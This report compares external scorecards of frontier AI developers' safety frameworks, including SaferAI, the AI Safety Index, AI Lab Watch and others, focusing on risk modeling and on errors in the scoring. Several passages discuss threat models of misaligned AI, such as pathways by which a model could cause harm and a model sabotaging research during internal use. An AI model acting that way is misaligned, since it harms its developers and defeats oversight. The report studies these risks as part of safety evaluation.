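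Version 3.0 also changed how Google DeepMind defines dangerous capabilities. For CBRN weapons, version 2.0 referred to specific things a model might help with, while version 3.0 refers to the uplift a model gives in "reference scenarios". SaferAI lowered the company's marks for being less precise. Using scenarios could be an improvement because it ties the capability to a path to harm, but only for readers who can see the scenarios.

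Few companies connect their thresholds to an acceptable level of risk. Google DeepMind scored 50% for showing that its thresholds keep the remaining risk within tolerance, OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Part of the problem is that companies have hardly set any risk tolerance. Meta scored highest for setting one, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

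The existing tolerances mostly describe severity. xAI refers to events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gives a probability. In the invented example, this would be like the developer calling a $10 million break-in unacceptable without saying how many break-ins a year would be too many. It could not work out from that whether its safeguards needed to remove half of the model's help or three-quarters of it.

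Google DeepMind's 50% for matching security levels to capabilities is odd, given that it scored only 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It also declines to set any risk acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. Its reasoning links capabilities to safeguards but doesn't cover how much risk would remain.

### How far copying would get a company

A company could reach the peer ceiling of 47% for risk identification by combining OpenAI's treatment of known risks with Meta's method for building scenarios, Cohere's way of rating harms, and a few practices from other companies. That score is about three times the median and 15 points above OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues take ceilings like this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible, but they note that a practice may not transfer from one company to another.

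SaferAI's ceiling for risk modeling, the score a company would get by combining the best practices of all the companies rated, is 49%. That is only eight points above Meta's score, so Meta could gain little by copying its competitors. On SaferAI's scale, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The ceiling reflects only what companies already do, so it is limited evidence of what is feasible. For unknown risks the ceiling is 10%, because no company has a process worth copying.

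On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The frontier companies might have something to learn from the others, or ambitious commitments may be easier to write when there is less pressure to carry them out. Which explanation is right matters little for risk identification. The ceiling there would still be about 43% if only the five frontier companies counted, because the smaller companies lead mainly on criteria with low weights or very low marks.

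The overall ceiling is uncertain because the March 2026 study gives three values for it. The abstract and executive summary give 54%, the results and conclusion 51%, and the appendix 52%. beSpacific's blog post *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an earlier figure of 53% from SaferAI's ratings site. It also quotes a best score of 35%, which matches the July 2025 edition.

The whole disagreement within the study comes from one dimension, risk analysis and evaluation, whose ceiling appears as 39%, 28% and 30%. The lower two numbers are not peer ceilings at all. They are the best scores achieved by a single company, OpenAI's 28% in the main table and Meta's 30% in the appendix. The appendix has the figures needed to check this. It divides the dimension into setting a risk tolerance, with a ceiling of 23% and a weight of 35%, and putting that tolerance into practice, with a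 ceiling of 48% and a weight of 65%:

0.35 × 23% + 0.65 × 48% = 39%

Averaging 39% with the ceilings of the other three dimensions gives 54%, which fits the study's own definition. The error also affects an argument in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a lack of methods may be holding back risk analysis, because its ceiling is low and only 11 points above the median. The correct gap is 22 points, which is still the smallest of the four but leaves more room for companies to improve by adopting what others already do.

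The appendix seems to date from before a last round of changes. Its top mark for showing that thresholds keep risk within tolerance is 25%, but the text gives Google DeepMind 50%. Its overall scores also differ slightly for several companies, including 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta, the same as in July 2025. The main table is the safest source for overall scores, since averaging its four dimension scores reproduces all twelve of them. The appendix marks for the individual risk identification criteria are not affected, since they add up to the scores in the main table.

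### Why Meta fell and xAI rose

In July 2025, Meta scored 33% on risk identification and xAI scored 5%. In the March 2026 study, they scored 23% and 22%. The 2025 scores come from the sheet published by the Future of Life Institute, which does not name the scorer, but they are almost certainly SaferAI's. The sheet divides risk identification into the same three parts as SaferAI's study, with the same weights. It also has nearly the same wording for most criteria and uses the same seven-step scale.

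| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, March 2026 | Risk modeling, July 2025 | Risk modeling, March 2026 | New framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 69% | 41% | No |
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 41% | 29% | No |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 36% | 18% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | 25% | 13% | Yes |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | 1% | 31% | Yes |

xAI's score rose because xAI changed its policy. The July 2025 marks presumably describe its draft of February 2025, which it replaced that August. Of the 17 points it gained on risk identification, about eight came from publishing risk models, where its mark went from 0% to 50%. Another five came from covering more known risks and four from outside validation.

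The same revision weakened other parts of xAI's framework. The final version drops the draft's commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards, and it uses "may" for many commitments where the draft used "would". The gains on risk identification should have added about four points to xAI's overall score, but the score fell from 18% to 16%. A reader who saw only the overall score would miss that the framework now contained the risk model that Stelling and colleagues rate as the best in the industry.

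Meta's score fell even though its framework did not change. Its mark for publishing risk models dropped from 90% to 50%, which alone lowered its risk identification score by more than six points. Lower marks for its method and for outside validation took off another five, and it regained two for justifying its exclusions.

The mark for publishing risk models also fell at other companies, from 75% to 25% at OpenAI and from 50% to 25% at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The criterion's wording and weight did not change. Anthropic and OpenAI, like Meta, had almost certainly kept the same documents, so the raters must have changed their view of what counts as a published risk model. By the time of the study, they may have been looking for something closer to xAI's list of steps.

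Over the same period, SaferAI scored known risks more generously. OpenAI's score for that part of risk identification rose from 30% to 63%, again for the same framework. Its risk modeling score halved, and its overall score was 33% both times. Anthropic's overall score moved by only one point, while its risk modeling score fell by 12. The totals in the first table stayed steady because large changes in SaferAI's judgement happened to cancel out.

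SaferAI ranked the companies other than xAI in the same order on risk modeling in both editions: Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind. Their scores all fell, including those of the three companies whose frameworks hadn't changed, which lost 12, 18 and 28 points. Google DeepMind's loss of 12 points therefore isn't evidence that its new framework is worse on risk modeling. xAI gained 30 points while the other four lost points, which makes it the one clear case of a developer improving its published risk modeling between the two editions.

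## The AI Safety Index: how its panels grade and what they found

Each expert on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index decides how much each piece of evidence matters, whereas SaferAI's researchers work from a fixed checklist. Readers can rarely tell why a company received a particular grade, and a company's risk models have very little effect on its overall grade.

### From evidence to a letter grade

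The fourth edition, which Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 7, 2026), grades Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Institute staff chose these companies partly by their April 11 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and partly by their continued investment in frontier systems. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on April 11, but staff kept it for one more edition.

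The Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. The last column of the table shows how much one indicator would count if a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, which the institute does not require.

| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Share of the overall grade per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests of the company's current flagship model, by its own staff and by outsiders | 6 | 2.8% |
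| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy, military use | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | The company's published policy on catastrophic risk | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed humans | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | Openness about models and risks, voluntary pledges, positions on regulation | 10 | 1.7% |

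Staff compile a grading sheet for each domain. For each indicator, they define it, briefly argue why it matters, quote relevant rules from the European Union and several US states, and fill in a column of evidence for each company. They prefer a company's own documents to secondary reports, but use journalism for practices that companies haven't disclosed. They also describe the Chinese regulatory system, because Chinese developers may pay more attention to draft laws and government standards than to voluntary pledges like those common in the United States.

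Part of the evidence comes from a survey that staff emailed to the companies on April 20, 2026. The institute counts 35 questions, although the four sections in its table of contents add up to 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, six about outside testing before release, three about AI models companies use internally, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Risk identification has no section of its own. The main change from earlier editions is in the questions on outside testing, which now ask whether a company pays its evaluators, shares governance ties with them or accounts for much of their business, so that reviewers can judge how independent the testing was.

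Seven reviewers received the sheets and survey answers on June 3: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur. Most are professors who work on AI safety or governance, and Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using absolute standards rather than a curve. Comments were optional.

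Staff average the reviewers' grades within each domain, then average the six domains. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. If four reviewers give a company's safety framework a B, a B-, a C+ and a C, the domain score is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 4 = 2.5. Changing the C to a B would raise the domain score by 0.25 and the overall score by only 0.04.

The institute seems to round down when it converts these averages to letter grades. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) even though its overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7), and the other eight overall grades in the tables fit the same rule. Rounding down also explains why OpenAI slipped from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a C in Summer 2026. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute still describes 2.28 as a C+ in its text.

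### How little a risk model can move the grade

Risk modeling appears as subsection 1.3 of the Safety Frameworks sheet, within the Risk Identification indicator, because the sheet follows SaferAI's structure. If a reviewer weighted the domain's four indicators equally and gave risk modeling SaferAI's 40% share of risk identification, its share of the overall grade would be:

1/6 × 1/4 × 40% = 1/60, or about 1.7%

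On those assumptions, a company that went from an F to an A+ on risk modeling would gain 0.07 points overall. That would not have changed the order of the top four companies in Summer 2026, whose scores were at least 0.27 points apart. It could have changed a letter grade, since OpenAI was 0.02 points short of a C+.

One of the ten indicators under Information Sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. With equal weights, it would also count for 1/60 of the overall score, as much as explaining how an AI model could cause a catastrophe. In SaferAI's study, about 14% of a company's score depends on risk modeling.

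The true figure could be higher or lower, because the institute sets no weights and reviewers don't publish theirs. A reviewer who saw risk models as the whole point of a safety framework could base the entire Safety Frameworks grade on them, which would make them a sixth of that reviewer's overall verdict. Another reviewer might skip subsection 1.3. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which approach was more common.

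### What the tests are supposed to show

Risk models can also affect the Risk Assessment domain, though none of its six indicators is about them. Three indicators cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether it runs human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without AI. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

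The sheet on dangerous capability evaluations gives the most detail on how companies reason. Staff reviewed the documents published with each company's flagship model and recorded the company's decision under its framework, its rationale, the tests it ran and how it ran them. They did this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment and manipulation.

A company's rationale should contain at least the outline of a risk model, because it has to explain why a test result means the danger is high or low. The table shows how five developers reached their conclusions about cyberattacks.

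| Company and model | Conclusion on cyber risk | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | No decision required under its framework | Roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High", below "Critical" | Could not produce complete working exploits on its own against well-defended real-world targets |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past the company's alert threshold, below its critical level | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but not by enough to reach the critical level |
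| Meta, Muse Spark | "Moderate" | Does not materially change the threat from network break-ins, mass exploitation of critical flaws, or large-scale fraud |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No risk level assigned | Similar to other frontier models and well below human professionals |

Of the five answers, only Meta's is stated in terms of harmful outcomes. A reader can dispute it on specific grounds, such as evidence that Muse Spark makes phishing cheaper. OpenAI describes a step an attacker would need to take on a path to harm. Anthropic and xAI compare their models with other models. Anthropic's comparison would settle the matter only if someone had already established how much Opus 4.6 helps attackers, and xAI's comparison also lacks an established baseline.

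Google DeepMind's reason is also a comparison, but the tests behind it have a clearer basis. Its first set of 50 challenges covers four skills attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using them, and avoiding detection. A newer, harder set simulates whole multi-stage attacks. The company chose the types of attack from intelligence about real ones, so its evaluators wrote the tests with an attacker's sequence of steps in mind. They could therefore see at which steps a model had improved, although the sheet does not show how a given score translates into more break-ins or larger losses.

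Opus 4.7 solves 96% of a 35-task subset of Cybench on the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledges that its newest models have nearly exhausted challenges of this type. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a model that slightly helps a criminal group from one that triples the group's success rate. Anthropic is looking for new measures, and the UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which is closer to Meta's break-in scenario than a set of separate puzzles is.

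### Weapons, sabotage and the missing baseline

For biological and chemical weapons, Meta again ties its conclusion to scenarios. It rated Muse Spark "high" risk before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to at least one scenario. Its tests include tasks on what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, the same idea as the bottleneck steps in its cyber framework. Meta then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

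Google DeepMind had experts design attack scenarios, divided them into stages, and compared the model's help with what someone could find on the web. This comparison serves the same purpose as the "chance of success without AI" column in the invented break-in, but it measures the quality of help instead of the chance that an attack works. The company acknowledges an "open question on the disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk", because written tests miss much of the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

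OpenAI set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to its "Critical" level, which concern laboratory work and biological design with little human help. GPT-5.5 stayed below them. Another OpenAI question set covers all five stages of creating a biological threat, so OpenAI has a sequence in mind, but the sheet does not record which stage OpenAI expects to stop most attackers. OpenAI also gave the model 156 troubleshooting questions on laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 people with doctorates. The comparison measures the model's skill, but someone would still have to work out how much a malicious novice gains from a model that can troubleshoot as well as an expert.

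Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement. Nine biologists and two chemists tested Opus 4.7 by acting as potential misusers. They found it good at pulling together published research but weak at anything that needed a new approach, and they had to steer it a lot to get through catastrophic scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said it was hard to be confident either way about its threshold for known ones. It applied strong safeguards anyway, which is reasonable when a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold.

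The evidence on xAI does not clearly connect the company's tests to its framework. The framework contains the five-step path to a biological or chemical weapon that SaferAI's researchers singled out. For Grok 4.1, the sheet lists tests of general knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, reading scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry. Each could correspond to a step in that path, but the sheet does not match tests to steps or give a risk level, both of which a reader of the framework would expect.

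The most developed example of a risk model in use concerns an AI model that might act against its own developer. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.7 by listing the pathways through which a misaligned model could cause serious harm. It reused six pathways from its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Because Opus 4.7 would be generally available, it added two more, one through research at other AI developers and one through major governments. Anthropic reasoned that these did not raise the risk much because Opus 4.7 was only slightly more capable than Opus 4.6, and it judged the overall risk "very low".

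That conclusion is qualitative, and outsiders would find it hard to check. But Anthropic's analysis accounts for the new routes to harm that open when a model is released more widely, even if the model stays the same, which no capability test can capture. On automated AI research, Anthropic set its task-based tests aside when making the decision and looked instead at whether AI progress had doubled in speed and whether the model could replace Anthropic's senior researchers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, made the second judgement based on conversations with staff and observations of their work.

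Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to the same risk. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take human engineers several hours, and left out the two that need internet access. The model scored too low to trigger an alert, which Google DeepMind treats as evidence that the model is unlikely to speed up AI research much. That inference is sound if a model would need those skills to speed up research, but not if it could help in other ways, such as handling routine coding for experiments.

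None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the flagship model the Index assessed. One reviewer called the omission "a big threat vector". An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model raises attackers' chance of completing a step. Without one, a company has to infer that increase from test scores or expert opinion.

The omission is less serious than it looks for at least two companies. Anthropic ran two trials for Opus 4.6, including one in which experts tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Opus 4.7 was only a modest step up, so those results are still informative. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial that compared novices doing laboratory work with several AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a control group that had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded the trial. The sheet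 lists no controlled trial from OpenAI since GPT-5. The Index focuses on one current model per company, which makes its evidence comparable but gives little credit to expensive studies that a developer can't repeat for every release.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after a period of broad internal use. That is early enough to address misuse by a criminal who needs public access, but too late if the model sabotages research inside OpenAI, because that danger begins as soon as employees start using the model. The problem with the schedule is visible only in a risk model that includes the sabotage scenario.

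### Grades across editions

The Future of Life Institute convened seven experts to grade six companies for the first edition of the AI Safety Index, in late 2024. A year later, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the third edition (Winter 2025), in which eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral and two indicators, both under Current Harms. Its panel had seven reviewers, one of them new, so two of the Winter 2025 reviewers must have left.

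Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 are the fairest editions to compare because Risk Assessment kept the same six indicators and Safety Frameworks kept the same four. The table covers the five companies that ranked highest in Winter 2025, using the Future of Life Institute's scorecard for that edition.

| Company | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Overall score, Winter 2025 | Overall score, Summer 2026 |
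|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | D | D- | D+ | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | D- | D- | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Meta rose from sixth place with a score of 1.10 in Winter 2025 to fourth with 1.32 in Summer 2026, when it got a D+ for Risk Assessment and a C- for Safety Frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed Risk Assessment.

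Four of the five companies in the table did worse on Risk Assessment than they had six months earlier, and none did better. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from a B (at least 3.0) to a C+ (below 2.7), so their averages dropped by more than 0.3 points. Their testing may have got worse, reviewers may have expected more of companies whose models had become much more capable, or the new panel may have been stricter. When only a few people grade a domain, replacing one generous reviewer with a strict one can move its average by a quarter of a point or more. Because the reviewers' grades are confidential, it is impossible to separate these explanations, and the drop is only weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI assess risk less carefully than before.

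Z.ai fell from a D+ to an F because staff found no details of any safety evaluation for its GLM-5 model. The company reported a score on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI model can find flaws in real software, but presented it as a measure of performance rather than danger.

Anthropic's overall score barely moved because its higher grades in other domains offset the fall in Risk Assessment. xAI's overall score dropped by 0.52, but its falls in the two domains closest to risk modeling can account for less than half of that. Its grades for governance and information sharing also fell. The domain grades are therefore more informative than the ranking about how well developers ground their risk assessments, and the evidence sheets are more informative still.

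Even the domain grades hide differences between companies, because a single letter covers a range of up to 0.4 points. All three leading companies got a C+ on Risk Assessment in Summer 2026, but the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI led with the broadest set of tests, while Google DeepMind was slightly behind because its model cards were less detailed.

As of autumn 2026, the Summer 2026 edition of the Index was the latest. The Future of Life Institute calls the Index biannual, so the next edition may appear around December 2026.

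### What reviewers said about risk models

The reviewers' written comments address risk models more directly than their grades do. The Summer 2025 panel criticized companies for usually leaving out the reasoning that links a test to a risk, and the Winter 2025 panel criticized them for lacking transparent threat modeling.

By Summer 2026, reviewers were crediting some developers for their threat modeling. They considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and named threat modeling among its strengths. They praised Meta for "strong threat modeling" and found some useful threat modeling in xAI's framework too. The institute also listed the greater detail on risk identification and threat modeling in Meta's framework as progress since the last edition. Meta had replaced its framework in April, so the praise probably reflects a change in the document.

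That praise did little to raise the grades. Anthropic got a B- for Safety Frameworks, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ and a C without any published praise for their threat modeling. Reviewers marked xAI down for having no clear decision-maker or oversight body, and criticised Meta for giving its board no power over releases. They also objected that developers had weakened earlier promises to pause. These are serious faults in a policy, but a low grade for them is weak evidence of whether the company understands how its models could cause harm.

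Reviewers also found gaps in Meta's risk modeling itself. They judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. This is a stronger criticism of the framework than of Meta's practice, since the company's report on Muse Spark spends 19 pages on those risks. Another comment was that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds, but the new framework publishes at least one, a 75% success rate on simple hacking challenges that triggers harder tests.

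One reviewer raised a more basic objection, citing an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The reviewer also thought the usual focus ignored harms that are already killing people. The criticism about how risks are chosen is largely fair for the test reports, but it goes too far if applied to the companies. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for which risks their frameworks cover, though neither shows how it applied them.

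The Index's design adds to the narrowness. Its definition of dangerous capability evaluations gives priority to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that improve themselves, and deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The sheet has no obvious place to credit a company that searched widely and found an unfamiliar danger. Staff quote the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which says that evaluations should include open-ended testing, but no indicator in the domain covers it.

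The institute's main recommendations don't ask any company to publish its risk models. They come closest when they ask Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. To follow its advice, Anthropic would need a risk model that links its test results to losses.

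## Other scorecards, and how far the raters agree

Since 2023, other outsiders have scored AI developers on a smaller scale than SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. None of them scores risk modeling separately, but their scorecards help in interpreting the two main ratings because they use different evidence and sometimes rank the same companies differently.

### Test results without a path to harm

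AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who rebuilt it in May 2025 and last updated it that September. He rates seven companies in seven categories and weights each category by its current importance for safety and by how informative his criteria are. Risk assessment counts for 27% of the total, preparing for models that scheme against their developers for 21%, and contributing to safety research for 14%. The other four categories are misuse, security, information sharing and planning.

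To do well on risk assessment, a company has to run dangerous capability evaluations and uplift trials, and prepare to check whether its models will behave well when the stakes are high. Stein-Perlman's summary of the category doesn't mention risk models. A company could therefore publish a detailed account of how its models might lead to harm and still score almost nothing if it kept its test results private.

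In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 69% for risk modeling, the highest score among the five developers that both SaferAI and the Index rate. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Meta 1% for risk assessment that same month. Both scores are defensible. Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results.

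He also had reason to distrust the tests Meta did publish. His *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) describes an earlier set of hacking tests on which Meta's models scored badly. Meta concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. When other researchers let a model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

The percentages on AI Lab Watch are rough. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. Stein-Perlman told another reader that the numbers were much better than any substitute he knew of. That may be true for wide gaps between companies, but Meta's overall 5% and xAI's 3% are too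 close to tell the two apart.

His second site, AI Safety Claims, comes closer to the subject of risk models. He started it in 2025 to examine whether companies explain why their test results mean a model is safe, and at the time he knew of almost no other analysis of this kind. His main complaint was that companies usually don't explain it, especially for biological and cyber risks. He gave several examples from the first half of 2025:

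- OpenAI said its o3 model was close to helping novices create known biological threats, but not there yet. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.
- Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. It repeatedly pointed out that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might be dangerous.
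- Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently get users through the "key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. The only results it shared were from six multiple-choice tests.

Google DeepMind's reason has the form of a risk model, since it refers to the steps most likely to stop an attacker. But to check this reason, an outsider would need to know which steps those are and how far the AI model got with each. Stein-Perlman asks companies to state what result would change their minds, which a company with a worked-out risk model could easily do. In the invented break-in, that result would be the level of help with lateral movement that pushes the expected loss above what the developer accepts.

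A risk model also helps evaluators decide how to score a test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. The higher figure is a better guide to how much a model could speed up research, because an engineer can run it several times and keep the best result. The lower figure might be more relevant to a break-in where one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

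These findings are more than a year old. OpenAI has since set numerical thresholds in advance for some of its biology tests, which addresses part of the complaint.

### Disclosure and presence

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on openness in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies and 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the Stanford team made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies it had never scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek.

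Each indicator is scored 0 or 1. For each one, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists what Anthropic has disclosed, the score, the reason for it, and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Anthropic got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. It got none for the size of its training data, which it treats as proprietary.

The scorers also gave Anthropic no point for its instructions to the people who write training data. Anthropic had described such instructions in earlier research, but the scorers couldn't tell whether it still used them. SaferAI's researchers gave the same reason for ignoring Anthropic's 2022 work on open-ended red teaming.

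One indicator on this index covers the pay and conditions of data workers, and a developer can satisfy it by disclosing that it doesn't know them. This is reasonable in an index of transparency, but it would be a poor way to judge a risk model, because a company could earn the point by publishing one whose steps an expert found implausible. The total out of 100 also includes questions about web crawlers and data licences, so readers can learn very little about risk modeling from it.

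METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which of nine elements, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, appear in each of the twelve published frameworks, without scoring them. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine, but SaferAI's overall scores for those six companies range from 18% to 34%. SaferAI's scores depend on how much a company has committed to, whereas METR records only whether it has written about a subject.

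Risk modeling is not one of the nine elements, but METR discusses it under capability thresholds. METR defines threat models as plausible pathways to catastrophic harm, yet its table of the threat models in each framework mostly lists areas of risk. Google DeepMind has five entries in the table and Meta has two, but SaferAI's March 2026 scores for risk modeling were 13% for Google DeepMind and 41% for Meta.

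The passages METR quotes from the frameworks are more useful than its tables. OpenAI says that it maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews and approves them. Google DeepMind says that it sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Both companies claim to have risk models that they don't publish in their frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework lists five chemical and biological scenarios, including one in which small groups with low or moderate skills can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

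### A 2023 scoring and an unused rubric

The oldest of these efforts predates most of the frameworks. On October 27, 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, and six companies published their safety policies the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group of 15 researchers compared the policies with the recommended practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the results.

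The researchers gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might have met, and none for one it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). Meta lost points mainly on securing its models and preventing their misuse, which are difficult for a company that lets anyone download its models.

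These percentages are much higher than SaferAI's because many of the government's practices were easy to meet. All six companies satisfied "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so the researchers suggested that its wording was too vague. Their published comments on the companies cover scaling policies, security, data and reporting, but not risk models. Anthropic was the only one of the six that had published a scaling policy, so there was little to assess on that subject.

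A year later, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues list it among the proposals that nobody had applied when they wrote their study. They object that broad criteria such as "robustness", one of the seven, name a good quality but don't specify which practices would demonstrate it.

A grader who applied that criterion to a risk model would presumably check whether its conclusion still holds if one of its assumptions is wrong. In the invented break-in, a developer that accepts an annual loss of $30 million has to limit attackers' success rate at lateral movement to 37.5%. If attackers succeeded at privilege escalation 75% of the time instead of 50%, the annual loss under the same safeguards could rise to $45 million. A framework that left no margin for such errors would deserve a low grade, even if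 it set out the steps clearly.

SaferAI's checklists include safety margins too, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could clearly define thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. An expert with a broad rubric could mark it down for that, but others would find those scores harder to check. Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria would also score well on the broader rubrics, but nobody has tested this.

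### Three rankings from the same month

SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Stein-Perlman all had current scores in July 2025, so that month is the best time to compare them. Later editions are harder to match. For example, Meta replaced its framework in the few months between SaferAI's March 2026 study and the Summer 2026 Index. The table ranks the five developers that all three raters cover, with scores in parentheses. The Index scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

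| Developer | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (35%) | 1 (2.64) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.10) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (1.76) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | 3 (22%) | 5 (1.06) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 5 (18%) | 4 (1.23) | 5 (3%) |

The three raters agree on which company ranks higher in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. They all put Anthropic above the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagree on the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI. Anthropic's first place is the most stable result, since the company also led every edition of SaferAI's ratings and the 2023 scoring.

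Any two of the three raters put eight of the ten pairs of companies in the same order, but two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that closely about one time in nine (14 of the 120 possible rankings). With so few companies, even a perfect match would be modest evidence that two scorecards measure the same thing, because a company with more safety staff may do better on almost any list.

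The overall scores are also a poor guide to risk modeling, so it is better to compare the categories closest to it. On risk assessment, the Index panel and Stein-Perlman both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, with Meta and xAI far behind. On risk modeling, SaferAI ranked Meta first, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The three rankings differ only in where they place Meta.

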